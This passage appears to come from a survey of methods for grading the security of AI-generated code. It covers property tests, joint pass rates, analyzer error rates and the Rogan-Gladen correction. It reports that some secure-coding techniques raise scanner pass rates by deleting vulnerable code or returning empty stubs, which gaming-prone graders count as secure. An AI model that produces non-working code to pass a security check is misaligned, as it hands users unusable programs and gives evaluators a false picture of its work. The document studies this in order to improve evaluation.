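| Adding sequences that make sense together | 8,541 | 65% | 6 of 6 | 0.6 seconds |
| Also favouring valid memory addresses | 7,915 | 59% | 6 of 6 | 0.03 seconds |
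| Only instructions that would not crash | 3,284 | 4% | 6 of 6 | 0.0009 seconds |

The best generator ran the fewest tests per second but found the addition bug about 100,000 times faster than the simplest one. Programs from the simplest generator executed 0.47 instructions on average before stopping, so most tests had no chance of revealing a leak. The number of tests in a benchmark report therefore means little without a description of the generator.

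The tester also has to decide what the observer can see. Hriţcu and colleagues let the observer read the public memory but not measure whether or when a run finishes. The password task in SusVibes involves a leak through response time, which a test that compared only the text of the responses would miss. But if the observer can see too much, harmless differences such as timestamps and random session numbers cause false alarms. Taken literally, noninterference would even forbid a login page, because its response depends on a stored password. Someone has to specify which dependence on secrets is acceptable, and for a real application that may be harder than writing the test.

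### How many seeded faults property tests catch

Researchers often compare tests by *mutation analysis*, the method Du and colleagues used. They plant small faults in copies of the code and count how many of these copies, or *mutants*, make a test fail. *Teralizer* (2025), a study of turning ordinary unit tests into property tests, illustrates how the two kinds of test differ with a function that returns the absolute value of a number. The function should return x if x ≥ 0 and −x otherwise. A mutant changes the condition to x = 0. A unit test that checks only x = 0 still passes, but a property test that tries positive numbers fails, because the mutant makes them negative.

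In *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, Ravi and Coblenz (2025) collected 426 programs that use Hypothesis, the most popular property-testing library for Python, and ran mutation analysis on 40 projects. On average, each property test found about 50 times as many mutants as a unit test did. Unit tests still caught more mutants in total, probably because the projects had far more unit tests. According to the study's totals, quoted in *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026), unit tests caught 1,365 of the 1,610 mutants that any test detected, property tests caught 467, and both caught only about 15%. The small overlap suggests that each kind of test finds faults that the other misses.

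The property tests found 76% of their mutants within the first 20 inputs and, according to Canedo, 96% within 350, so more inputs would have added little. That may not apply to security flaws, which often need a rare input to trigger them, whereas many mutants break a program on common inputs.

Ravi and Coblenz also found that tests for exceptions, for the type of a result, and for whether a collection contains an item were over 19 times as effective as other property tests. These simple checks work well on faults that disrupt a program's normal operation, but they would miss an unpacker that writes to the wrong place without raising an error.

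### Properties that language models write

Writing good properties takes time and knowledge of the program, which is one reason developers use property-based tests less than ordinary tests. Language models could do some of this work. In *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023), Vikram, Lemieux and colleagues asked models to turn the documentation of 40 Python functions into property tests. With the best model and prompt, 41% of the tests ran and passed on the existing code, and the tests captured at most 21% of the documented properties. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* adds that many of the properties were either trivial, such as checking only a result's type, or false for the function being tested.

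Agents did much better two years later. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had Claude Opus 4.1 read Python code and documentation, propose properties, run the tests, and check each failure before reporting a bug. On 933 modules from 100 packages, the agent produced 984 reports at an average cost of $5.56 each. The researchers reviewed 50 reports, sampled from the 80% that the model had scored highest. They judged 56% of the 50 valid bugs and 32% worth reporting to the developers.

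Even people found it difficult to decide what counted as a bug. The two reviewers' first verdicts agreed only moderately more often than chance would predict. In one case, the agent tested whether a function that computes the date of Easter always returns a Sunday. It found dates that were not Sundays, but the maintainers explained that this was intended, because the function can use another calendar system. A grader that used this seemingly obvious property would have failed a correct program.

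*PBT-Bench* (Jing, 2026) tests whether agents can find a rule in a library's documentation, write it as a test, and generate the rare inputs for which the code breaks it. The benchmark contains 365 bugs planted in 40 Python libraries, chosen so that ordinary random inputs almost never trigger them. Depending on the model, agents found between 42.1% and 83.4% of the bugs.

*A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) covers ten existing programs and reports 65 new bugs that maintainers confirmed. Most of the bugs its main tool found were wrong results, which a crash detector would miss. Of the tests, 78% checked a property stated in the documentation. This reliance on documentation is a limitation for security, because documentation, like coding requests, often omits the security requirement.

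Few researchers have used property tests to grade the security of AI-written code, and no published benchmark appears to rely on them for its verdicts. Maaz and colleagues describe a related system by He and others, in which one model writes code while another writes property tests from the task description and sends any failures back to the first. That system is meant to improve the code, and its properties check whether the code does its task. The strong results of property tests on ordinary bugs suggest that testing security properties is feasible, but nobody has yet measured how often a grader based on them would be wrong.

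### The oracle problem inside the property

The main objection to property-based testing is that it only moves the oracle problem. The tester needs the right property instead of the right output for every input, and a wrong property makes every verdict based on it unreliable. Claessen and Hughes found no errors in their expression-matching program, but they did find errors in its specification, which may have taken more work to write correctly than the program.

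A property can be true and well tested but too weak to catch a bug. Canedo develops an air traffic control simulator in which an aircraft waiting to land should circle a given point. One aircraft flew the correct pattern 8.5 nautical miles from that point. Property tests for this manoeuvre passed throughout because they checked the order of the turns and straight sections but not the aircraft's location.

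The property can also take its expected value from the code it tests. One of Canedo's tests compared the width of the waiting pattern with the expected width, allowing a difference of 6%. A planted fault reduced the aircraft's speed and made the pattern 24% too narrow. The test still passed because it computed the expected width with the simulator's own function at the same wrong speed. The same could happen with an archive test that uses the unpacker's own code to work out where each file belongs, then checks that the file is there. If that code accepts a hostile name, the expected and actual locations will be wrong in the same way, and no archive will make the test fail.

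This risk is greatest when a tool or a model derives the property from the finished program. *Generating Property-Based Regression Tests from Source Code Semantics* (2026) describes a tool that does this deliberately, to detect later changes in behaviour. On one collection of programs, its tests caught 64.3% of the mutants in static methods, compared with 55.6% for unit tests from an established generator. Such tests are useful to a developer whose program already works, but if the original program is vulnerable, they treat the vulnerability as correct behaviour and may fail a version that repairs it.

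One reply is that moving the problem still makes it easier. The archive rule is one sentence that a security expert can review, and it applies to every unpacker any model writes. A tester can also write the rule before seeing the code, so the rule need not repeat the code's mistakes. This approach works less well for requirements that are hard to state in a sentence, such as who may change a patient's record.

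Testers can also check a property by planting faults in a correct program and seeing whether the test fails. Canedo planted 366 faults in four parts of the simulator. The property tests caught only three that the hand-written tests missed, while the hand-written tests caught 64 that the property tests missed. When Canedo changed one property test to take its expected value from published flight procedures, the test caught eight more of 46 faults. Making the opposite change to a sound test lost four of 19. Canedo recorded the predictions beforehand, which makes the explanation more convincing, but all the data come from one system and one author.

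Canedo argues that standard checks for vacuous properties would not have found this defect. These checks look for parts of a property that don't affect the verdict, but here both sides of the comparison affect it and are always wrong together.

Ordinary mutants can be a poor test of a security property because many of them are unrelated to security. For example, the archive property should still pass if a mutant unpacker gives an extracted file the wrong date. *Property-Based Mutation Testing* (2023) therefore counts a mutant as caught only if it makes the program violate the stated property, and excludes from the score mutants that cannot violate it. No procedure can automatically identify all the mutants that should be excluded, so a person may still need to explain a low score. Vikram and colleagues instead have a language model write faulty versions that break a particular property, and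 count the property as covered if the test catches at least one of them.

For the archive program, suitable faults would include removing the check on names, checking names but not links, and omitting the check for one archive format. If the test misses any of these, either the rule or the generator needs fixing. If it catches them all, the property can detect at least those mistakes. Canedo warns that people who plant faults by hand tend to choose the ones they had in mind when they wrote the property. Faults from past CVEs, or from programs that other people or models wrote, would be a more independent test.

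## Programs that pass a security check because they do not work

An unpacker that does nothing passes all four checks on the archive program, because it never reads an archive or writes a file. A web application that refuses every request is just as hard to exploit. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* that a program that returns a constant or leaves out the requested operation may never reach the dangerous step.

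These verdicts are right in a narrow sense, since nobody can exploit an empty program, but a security pass rate does not measure how well a model writes secure code. *DeepGuard* (2026) describes one such rate, which He and Vechev used in 2023 to evaluate SVEN, a method for making models write safer code. This rate divides the number of secure programs by the number of distinct programs that compile. An empty function compiles, so it counts as a success. *CAT-RAG* (2026) still uses a security-only rate as its primary measure, although it adds a joint measure on one benchmark.

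### Four ways to count the same programs

Suppose a model writes n programs for a task. Of these, c pass the functional tests and b pass both the functional and the security tests. Write choose(a, k) for the number of ways to pick k items from a. Patir and colleagues use three measures, each averaged over the tasks:

- pass@k = 1 − choose(n − c, k) / choose(n, k)
- secure-pass@k = 1 − choose(n − b, k) / choose(n, k)
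- secure@pass_k = 1 − choose(c − b, k) / choose(c, k)

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k programs picked at random passes the functional tests, and the fraction in its formula is the chance that all k fail. Secure-pass@k is the chance that at least one of the k programs both works and is secure. For the last measure, *conditional security*, programs are picked only from those that work. With one program per task, secure-pass@1 is the joint pass rate, and conditional security is the share of working programs that are secure.

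The same program has to pass both the functional and the security tests, as *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) states explicitly. Otherwise a model could pass the functional tests with one program and the security tests with another. For example, if a model writes one working but vulnerable program and four empty ones, it gets perfect scores for function and security over the five attempts, but its secure-pass@5 is zero because no single program passes both sets of tests.

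Dai and colleagues consider the joint pass rate too strict, because a developer may easily finish a program that lacks only a few lines. Their measure, SAFE, gives partial credit for function:

SAFE@k = (1/k) × Σ secureᵢ × (e^pᵢ − 1) / (e − 1)

Here secureᵢ is 1 if the scanners find no vulnerability in program i and 0 if they do, and pᵢ is the share of functional tests it passes. A secure program scores 0 if it passes no functional tests, about 0.38 if it passes half, and 1 if it passes all of them.

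These measures can rank two models differently on the same outputs. For example, in a test of ten tasks with one program each, Model A writes nine working programs, six of them secure, and one empty program. Model B writes four secure, working programs and six empty ones.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security pass rate | 70% | 100% |
| pass@1 | 90% | 40% |
| secure-pass@1 | 60% | 40% |
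| Conditional security | 67% | 100% |
| SAFE@1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Model B has perfect scores for security pass rate and conditional security, but Model A produces more usable code. Conditional security doesn't count the empty programs as secure, but it also doesn't show how many there are. If each of B's six failed programs passed nine of ten functional tests, its SAFE score would rise to 0.91 and its other scores would stay the same. A developer willing to make small repairs might then prefer B.

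Liang and colleagues report how many programs fall into each of four groups: working and secure, working but insecure, broken but secure, and broken and insecure. With one program per task, a reader can calculate every measure in the table except SAFE from those four counts.

### Safety techniques that delete the risky code

The four safety techniques that Dai and colleagues tested often raised the security rate by breaking the program. SVEN and SafeCoder train a model on secure and vulnerable examples. CodeGuard+ steers the model's choice of words as it writes. PromSec scans the finished code and revises the prompt until the scanner finds nothing. Earlier evaluations had mostly measured security on one set of tasks and functionality on another, so they couldn't show whether the secure programs worked.

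In one task, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a small open model, had to write code that creates a set of files, each containing a random number. Its program passed every functional test but allowed path traversal. With CodeGuard+, the same model returned only the import lines and the function declaration, so the scanners had no vulnerable code to flag.

The researchers then inspected the cases on BigCodeBench in which a technique had turned this model's working but insecure program into a secure but broken one. Their percentages correspond to 183 cases. In 143 of them, the technique had removed the vulnerable code. Eight outputs were junk, such as the word "task" repeated, and nine were unrelated to the request. In another eight, the new program still had a vulnerability that the scanners had missed. PromSec removed code in 58 of its 63 cases, as one would expect from a loop that stops when the scanner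 finds nothing. The inspection covered one model and only programs that ended up broken, so it doesn't show how often the techniques delete code in general.

The techniques also broke programs that had been both secure and working. For most combinations of technique and model on BigCodeBench, between 20% and 60% of these programs stopped working but stayed secure. These failures do not change a rate that measures only security.

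On BigCodeBench, PromSec with GPT-3.5-Turbo raised the share of programs that passed Bearer and the share that passed Bandit by about nine percentage points each. But the share that passed all functional tests fell from 51% to 32%, the joint pass rate fell from 32% to 24%, and SAFE fell from 0.44 to 0.38.

CodeGuard+ did improve the joint pass rate of CodeLlama and Mistral on BigCodeBench, but the researchers had helped it by choosing its constraints from the weaknesses that scanners found in each base model's code. The two joint measures sometimes gave conflicting results. With GPT-4o on the extended SecCodePLT tasks, PromSec lowered the joint pass rate from 4.0% to 3.5% but raised SAFE from 0.107 to 0.123. It apparently produced fewer programs that were both secure and fully working, but brought more of the secure ones close to working.

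### What "7 to 21 times" measures

Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gap in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* They tested SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec on CodeSecEval, a Python benchmark whose unit tests check function and security together. They mainly report that static analyzers overestimate security by 7 to 21 times and that 37–60% of "secure" outputs do not work. The table gives the underlying figures as percentages of all the programs they requested.

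| | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeQL finds no flaw | 66.3% | 64.8% | 98.5% |
| Program does not run correctly | 46.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |
| Program passes the unit tests | 5.8% | 3.0% | 13.3% |
| All graders accept the program | 7.0% | 10.2% | 15.5% |

For PromSec, the share of programs that pass CodeQL is 7.4 times the share that pass the unit tests. For SafeCoder, it is 21.6 times. A program can fail those tests because it is vulnerable or because it is broken, so these ratios show how much more common a clean CodeQL scan is than usable, secure code, but not how many vulnerabilities CodeQL missed.

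The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much broken code contributes. Only 40% of PromSec's programs ran correctly, so broken code accounts for a factor of at least 2.5. The remaining factor, at most three, includes both missed vulnerabilities and programs that ran but gave wrong results. For SafeCoder, code that did not run accounts for a factor of at least 1.8, leaving a factor of at most 12.

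The headline figure of 37–60% also needs correcting and, if anything, understates the problem, because it is a share of all requested programs, not of those that CodeQL passed. The share of CodeQL's "secure" programs that did not run must lie between 44% and 57% for SafeCoder, 50% and 69% for SVEN, and 59% and 61% for PromSec, based on the same table and the number of requests that produced no program.

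The figures in the last row of the table are hard to use as a reference until someone explains a discrepancy. The row is supposed to count only programs that CodeQL, Bandit, GPT-4o and the unit tests all accept, but its figures are higher than those for the unit tests alone, which is impossible if every accepted program also had to pass the unit tests.

Some of the failures were less serious than the word "broken" suggests. In one task, PromSec had to write a function that creates an encryption key. Its script creates a suitable key but doesn't define the function, so the tests could not call it. Another program failed outright because it used an operation that its input did not support, yet CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all rated it secure.

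The clearest evidence comes from a test in which Tessa and colleagues replaced the security advice in the prompts' comments with its opposite, for example telling the model to disable input validation. PromSec's pass rate on CodeQL rose slightly, from 98.5% to 99.4%, while the share of programs that did not run correctly rose from 60.0% to 70.8% and the share that passed the unit tests fell from 13.3% to 3.1%. The models in this study are all several years old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones, but an analyzer would still pass an empty program whichever model wrote it.

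### Secure code that fails the functional tests

A joint measure can have the opposite flaw and reject a program that fails the functional test only because it is more secure than the test allows. Patir and colleagues had models criticise and revise their own code. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini on CWEval, this raised conditional security from 71.3% to 95.8% but lowered the joint pass rate from 60.5% to 57.1%. The number of programs that worked but were vulnerable fell from 29 to 3, and the number that worked and were secure fell from 72 to 68. The small drop in the joint rate was not statistically significant, but revision reduced the total number of working programs from 101 to 71.

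Some of the lost programs contained sensible security improvements. One task involved encryption in CBC mode. The revised program used GCM, a newer mode that also detects tampering, so the functional test failed when it tried to decrypt the result as CBC. In another task, Qwen2.5-14B replaced a required system command with a built-in way of listing files. This prevented command injection but did not reproduce the required behaviour.

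Patir and colleagues treat both changes as departures from the task, which seems right. If other software has to read the encrypted data as CBC, it cannot use the output of a program that writes GCM. The case is different when a functional test depends on something the task never mentioned.

In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Farinha (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a set of security requirements along with each of BaxBench's 28 scenarios. Six applications failed functional tests that the model had passed without the requirements. Two had ordinary coding errors, but the other four were stricter than the task required. For instance, one rejected passwords shorter than eight characters, while the functional test used a five-character password.

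The problem is greater when the task specifies less. In *DUALGAUGE*, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2025) describe a benchmark of 307 tasks written in plain language, with no function names or partial code. They inspected 15 functional failures, of which 14 involved the wrong form of output rather than a wrong computation. For example, models wrapped a result in extra structure or wrote a command-line tool where the tests required a service.

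Farinha also tried the security requirements on 59 of DualGauge's tasks, using Claude Opus 4.7. On 23 tasks, the code went from failing at least one security test to passing them all, but on 17 of those it failed at least one functional test. Farinha attributes seven of the 17 failures to code that enforced a security requirement the test did not expect, four to details the task had not specified, four to the test environment, and two to mistakes by the model. These attributions come from one person, who also wrote the security requirements and knew the results. Still, they suggest that a joint pass rate can substantially understate how much secure code a model writes. Benchmark designers could avoid many of these errors by stating in the task whatever the functional tests assume.

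### Making sure that the attack meets a working program

A joint measure filters out an empty program, but it can miss one that works on ordinary inputs and fails on anything that resembles the attack. For example, an unpacker might handle flat archives but reject every archive that contains folders. If the functional tests use only flat archives, the unpacker passes them, and it resists the attack only because it can't handle folders.

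The remedy is to also test harmless inputs that resemble the attack, as CASE-Bench does. For the unpacker, these would be archives with several levels of folders and unusual but legitimate file names. The grader would extract them with the same command and settings it uses for the hostile archive.

Other graders include a harmless step in the attack itself. In BaxBench's login scenario, as Farinha describes it, one security test begins by logging in with a valid account. If that login fails, the test ends without a result and the grader records the application as "not assessed". This is better than recording it as secure, but readers need to know how many applications were not assessed. In Farinha's experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, an attack succeeded against nine of 23 assessed applications without the requirements and three of 18 with them. The number not assessed rose from five to ten,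 while the number that both worked and resisted the attacks rose only from 17 to 18.

The functional and security tests should also use the same interface to the program. Suppose the functional tests call an unpacking function directly, while the security tests start the program from the command line. If the command-line version crashes at startup, every attack fails and the program passes both sets of tests.

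DualGauge avoids this by deriving both sets of tests from the same description and running them through one script:

1. A language model reads the generated program and writes a script that starts it, supplies an input and captures the output.
2. The system tries the script on one test. If that fails, the model may repair the script or install missing software, but it may not change the program.
3. The system uses the same script and environment for all the remaining functional and security tests.

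A program that cannot start may pass the security tests, but it fails the functional tests. On DualGauge's Python tasks, GPT-5 passed all the functional tests on 38.6% of tasks and all the security tests on 34.5%, but both on only 14.8%. That is close to the roughly 13.3% expected if the two outcomes were unrelated, so passing the security tests was almost no indication that a program worked.

Even with a shared script, the grader must still decide why an attack failed. In one DualGauge example, two programs receive a hostile file path and both return nothing. One rejects the path before accessing the disk, while the other tries to open the file and happens to fail. To tell them apart, DualGauge gives a language model the code, the output, a record of which statements ran, and a description of what the attack must not achieve. The model's verdicts agreed closely with human labels.

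A judge that can read the code may pass a program that never ran. A fault in DualGauge's script generator initially stopped 22 of Farinha's 59 programs from starting. Yet 44 of the 59 passed every security test, so at least seven of those 44 had not started. After Farinha repaired the fault, the number passing every security test rose only to 46, while the number passing both sets of tests rose from 11 to 18. Even then, the judge passed two programs on every security test although their code had not run. Benchmark designers could check whether a judge does this by submitting an empty program, which should never be judged secure.

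## Missed flaws and the error they put into reported rates

Usually nobody knows the right verdict on a working program that a model has just written, because being certain would mean finding every flaw in it. Researchers therefore test graders on *control programs*, such as an empty program, whose right verdict they know in advance. They also check samples of the graded programs by hand. Both methods give error rates, which researchers can in principle use to correct a benchmark's published figure.

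### Six checks on one grader

Yu and colleagues tested the exploit-based grader of CASE-Bench in six ways.

| What they graded | Required outcome | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The project's original vulnerable code | Passes the functional tests, attack succeeds | 145 of 145 tasks |
| The developers' fixed code | Passes the functional tests, attack fails | 145 of 145 |
| A secure alternative by an independent reviewer | Passes the functional tests, attack fails | 143 of 145 |
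| Code that refuses every request | Fails the functional tests | 145 of 145, after changes to six tasks |
| The same code, repeatedly | Same verdict each time | 145 of 145, after changes to three tasks |
| Programs that experts also attacked by hand | Grader and experts agree | 95.7% agreement |

The vulnerable code shows that the attack works in the test environment. Because it passes the functional tests, it also shows that those tests don't already require the security property. The fixed code rules out an attack that succeeds against any code. The independent alternative checks whether the grader accepts a defence that the developers didn't think of. In the two tasks where the alternative failed, the developers' own fix passed, so those tasks can be solved.

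The perfect scores come from the benchmark after it was repaired, so they shouldn't be read as error rates. Yu and colleagues dropped candidates whose attack did not reproduce, and 38 of the remaining tasks needed a second round of review. For six tasks, code that refused every request passed the functional tests until the experts strengthened the tests. The comparison with manual attacks is the best guide to errors on new code, and there the grader and the experts disagreed on 4.3% of programs.

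Developers' fixed code is also an imperfect control, because some official fixes are incomplete, as the work on CyberGym showed. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of the archive flaw in plexus-utils, a Java library common in projects built with Maven. In 2016 its developers added a check on where files would be written, which stopped the reported attack but left a gap that they closed more than nine years later. A benchmark that used the 2016 version as its secure control would have counted a correct alarm about the gap as a mistake.

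Liang and colleagues checked their security tests with secure programs, deliberately vulnerable ones, repeat runs and human review. They write that these steps reduce errors but do not eliminate them, in part because reviewers may share the same assumptions about what a task means.

### Looking for flaws among the programs that passed

Control programs may not resemble the code that models write, so researchers also audit samples of graded programs. The choice of programs determines what an audit can measure. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) reports an audit of programs that two analyzers had flagged, in which 82% of CodeQL's alarms and 74% of Semgrep's were real. These figures measure precision, but not how many flaws the analyzers missed in programs without alarms.

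*SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) used Bandit and Semgrep to grade code that six models wrote for tasks covering nine weakness classes. In six of the classes, neither tool flagged anything. The researchers then read 15 programs from each of those six classes and found that 24 of the 90 were vulnerable. Fourteen of these were among the 15 programs for the cross-site scripting task, where a flaw lets an attacker run scripts in someone else's browser. Seven more involved weak cryptography. All 30 programs for the certificate check and hard-coded password classes were secure.

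The tools flagged about 12% of all the programs. Adding the vulnerable programs they missed would raise that share to roughly 30%, going by the published counts and assuming the 90 programs were typical of their classes.

Another approach is to grade the same programs twice and investigate the disagreements. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this with 2,450 working programs that coding agents wrote for 347 tasks. One set of security tests came from the projects' developers. A language model wrote the other set, with instructions to check for the effect of an attack and not for details of the developers' fix. The two sets agreed on 2,271 programs. The researchers took the shared verdict as correct for those and settled the other 179 by attacking each program and checking the results by hand.

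| | Developers' tests | Model-written tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerable programs flagged | 98.3% | 98.6% |
| Secure programs flagged | 16.7% | 2.8% |
| Share of programs reported secure (derived) | 22.8% | 26.2% |

The researchers' final labels counted 25.9% of the programs as secure. The developers' tests gave a lower figure, mainly because many of them required a detail of the original fix. Zhao and colleagues had found the same problem in SusVibes. Agents had written at least one secure program for 183 tasks. The developers' tests rejected every secure program on 33 of those tasks, and the model-written tests did so on four.

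The recall figures don't account for flaws that both sets of tests missed. A program with such a flaw counts as secure, so this method can find only the mistakes on which the two sets differ. The published percentages imply that 511 programs passed both sets. If one in ten of those were vulnerable, the recall of the developers' tests would fall from 98.3% to 95.7%. Shared mistakes are plausible because both sets target the same historical flaw and had to distinguish the same vulnerable version from the same fixed one.

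Hand labels can also be wrong, or at least disputed. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) asked two software engineering experts, with seven and eight years of experience, to label the same 50 generated programs. They agreed on 33. One expert judged 30 programs secure and the other 17, so the sample's security rate was 60% or 34%, depending on whose labels are taken as correct. Most of the disagreement came from one expert being stricter. In the *SecDrift* audit, the two reviewers agreed more often, on 75 of 90 programs. All 15 disagreements were about whether an unflagged program was vulnerable.

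### Two verdicts on 28,984 programs

Yu and colleagues compared a static analyzer with their attacks on every working program from their main experiment. The conditions favoured the analyzer, which combined CodeQL with a similar tool, Joern, ran only rules for the weakness the task involved, and counted only alarms about the code the model had written.

| | Attack failed | Attack succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
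| No alarm | 5,138 | 8,778 |
| Alarm | 1,901 | 13,167 |

The analyzer's verdict differed from that of the attacks on 36.8% of the programs. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.25, compared with 0.90 between the attacks and the experts' manual audit. Measured against the attacks, the analyzer had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.60. The programs it missed included some that checked the bounds of a memory block but were off by one. It also flagged 27% of the programs on which the attack had failed.

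In the table, attacks succeeded on 21,945 of the 28,984 working programs (76%), while the analyzer flagged 15,068 (52%). Of the 13,916 programs that the analyzer passed, 63% were exploitable. The experiment produced 49,590 programs in total, including those that did not work, so the joint pass rate would be 28% with the analyzer and 14% with the attacks.

Neither verdict can be taken as the truth, since a failed attack does not rule out a flaw. For the 1,901 programs that had an alarm but resisted the attack, the alarm could be false, or the program could have a real flaw that this attack did not trigger. If all of them had real flaws, 82% of the programs would be vulnerable instead of 76%. Some of the 5,138 programs that passed both graders may also be vulnerable, but the number cannot be determined from the table.

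The attack variants give some idea of how many exploitable programs a single attack misses. On the 40 tasks where Yu and colleagues tried them, the variants broke 7.3% of the programs that had resisted the original attack. If the same share held for all 145 tasks, about 510 more programs would count as exploitable, and the joint pass rate would fall from 14.2% to 13.2%.

An attacker that adapts to the code could do better than prepared variants. Iranmanesh and colleagues had one agent repair a known flaw and another attack the repaired program, using 101 CVEs. In 41% of runs, the second agent found a new way to exploit the same flaw after the repair had blocked the first attack. This figure isn't directly comparable with 7.3%, because the repairing agent had seen the attack it needed to block and could easily have written a repair too specific to that attack. Still, the result suggests that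 three prepared variants are an easy test.

### The standard correction

Epidemiologists have a similar problem with medical tests. When a test misses some infected people and flags some healthy ones, the share of positive results is a bad estimate of how common the disease is. Rogan and Gladen published the usual correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes the same formula for language models that grade answers.

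Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it in a few lines. For a security grader, let p be the true share of vulnerable programs, r the grader's recall, and f its *false-alarm rate*, the share of secure programs that it flags. The share of all programs that it flags, q, consists of correct alarms and false ones:

q = r × p + f × (1 − p)

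Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

The first equation also shows why Semgrep's near-perfect overall rate in the study by Firouzi and Ghafari was luck. Their figures imply that Semgrep flagged 54% of the vulnerable programs and about 32% of the secure ones. If another model wrote vulnerable code 80% of the time instead of 39%, and Semgrep's error rates stayed the same, the share of programs it flagged would rise only from about 40% to 50%.

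A grader shrinks any change in the true rate by the factor r − f. The correction reverses this by dividing by r − f, which also magnifies every error in q, r and f. In an HIV survey that Edwards and colleagues use as an example, 5.3% of 225 pregnant women tested positive. The correction lowers the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mostly because the study that supplied the error rates included only 32 uninfected people.

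The formula fails when r equals f, because the grader then flags vulnerable and secure programs equally often, as it does when it flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports such a case, in which an automatic judge found no defects in a batch of AI agents' conversations but human reviewers confirmed 23. No adjustment to the judge's rate of zero could have recovered them. The same applies to the six weakness classes in which Bandit and Semgrep flagged nothing.

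### A correction that fails

CASE-Bench supplies everything needed to try the formula on a security grader. Yu and colleagues also ran their analyzer on the known versions of each task's code. It missed 17% of the vulnerable versions and flagged 13% of the fixed ones, so r is 0.83 and f is 0.13. On the generated programs, q was 0.52. The corrected share of vulnerable programs, a figure derived from the published ones, is

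p = (0.52 − 0.13) / (0.83 − 0.13) ≈ 0.56

The correction raises the estimate from 52% to 56%, still well below the 76% of the same programs on which attacks had succeeded. The gap is too large to be explained by the small number of known versions. With 145 versions of each kind, Rogan and Gladen's formula for the uncertainty gives a 95% interval of about 50% to 62%. The tasks aren't fully independent, since six projects supply 67 of them, but even an interval twice as wide would reach only 68%.

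Mistakes by the attack-based grader don't explain the gap either. The 56% figure would be right only if about a quarter of the successful attacks were spurious, which is unlikely given the grader's 95.7% agreement with manual attacks. Any flaws that the attacks missed would make the gap larger.

The error rates must therefore have been different. Measured against the attacks on generated code, the analyzer's recall was 0.60 instead of 0.83, and its false-alarm rate was 0.27 instead of 0.13. The formula necessarily returns 76% with these values, because they come from the same table as the 76%.

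One likely reason is that models and developers make different mistakes. In the libjpeg-turbo task, the developers had left out a check, whereas generated code often contains something that looks like a defence. Yu and colleagues estimate that 10% of the exploitable programs did call a suitable safeguard. In tasks where the developers' fix had also changed other files, 14% of the exploitable programs protected the new code but relied on an unchecked value from elsewhere in the project. An analyzer that recognises the safeguard may pass such programs.

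The tasks also have different weights in the two sets of programs. Each task has one known vulnerable version, but models wrote an average of 200 working programs per task. If the analyzer can't detect a mistake that models make repeatedly on one task, it misses one known version and perhaps a hundred generated programs. A third possibility is that the analyzer's rules were fitted to the known versions. Yu and colleagues say they calibrated the rules on those versions, and if this included adjusting them, the measured error rates would be too low for any other code.

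### Error rates that change with the tasks

Edwards and colleagues say that error rates have to be *transportable*, meaning that they also hold for the population in the main study. That condition failed here, and it seems hard for static analyzers to meet. Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep and Bandit on working programs from three benchmarks. The table shows the results for one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, with the last column derived from their figures.

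| Benchmark | Insecure programs | Insecure programs flagged | Secure programs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SecEvalPlus | 62% | 4% | 2% |
| BaxBench | 41% | 32% | 36% |
| RiskyPy | 46% | 94% | 86% |

Recall ranged from 4% to 94% across the benchmarks, even though the model and the tools stayed the same. Part of the reason is how researchers chose the tasks. RiskyPy kept a task only if an analyzer had flagged a model's solution to it, so high recall was almost guaranteed. Many of the weaknesses in SecEvalPlus have no textual pattern for a rule to match. On BaxBench, the most frequent alarm was about a network setting that the task required. The benchmarks also define insecurity differently. SecEvalPlus uses security tests, BaxBench uses attacks, and RiskyPy uses a language model's judgement.

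The tools' high recall on RiskyPy is of little use because they flagged nearly everything. On BaxBench, they flagged secure programs slightly more often than insecure ones. Because the two rates, r and f, are so close, a change of one percentage point in the share of flagged programs would move the corrected rate by about 30 points.

Older results are similarly unstable. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer* (2026) cites 79% recall for CyberSecEval's detector, measured against manual labels, but Peng and colleagues found that the detector flagged only 29% of the benchmark's own vulnerable samples. The same paper also cites findings that CodeQL detected the targeted weakness in 18% of Copilot's programs for SecurityEval, while manual inspection found it in 74%.

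Error rates can differ between models that answer the same questions. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) studied language models that graded other models' exam answers. In biology, the separation between right and wrong answers, which corresponds to r − f, was 0.38 when one judge graded Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 when it graded Gemma 3 12B. Fiedler shows that correcting one model's result with another model's error rates introduces bias, and that the bias grows as the separation shrinks. In one comparison, the correction favoured the wrong model with high confidence. Nobody has shown that security graders behave the same way, but models write code differently, so an analyzer probably misses a different share of flaws from one model to another.

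A security rate corrected for the oracle's errors deserves little trust if the error rates used in the correction come from a different benchmark, historical bugs or another model's code. The correction can still show how sensitive the reported rate is to those errors. Readers should know if plausible error rates turn a reported 10% into anything from 5% to 40%.

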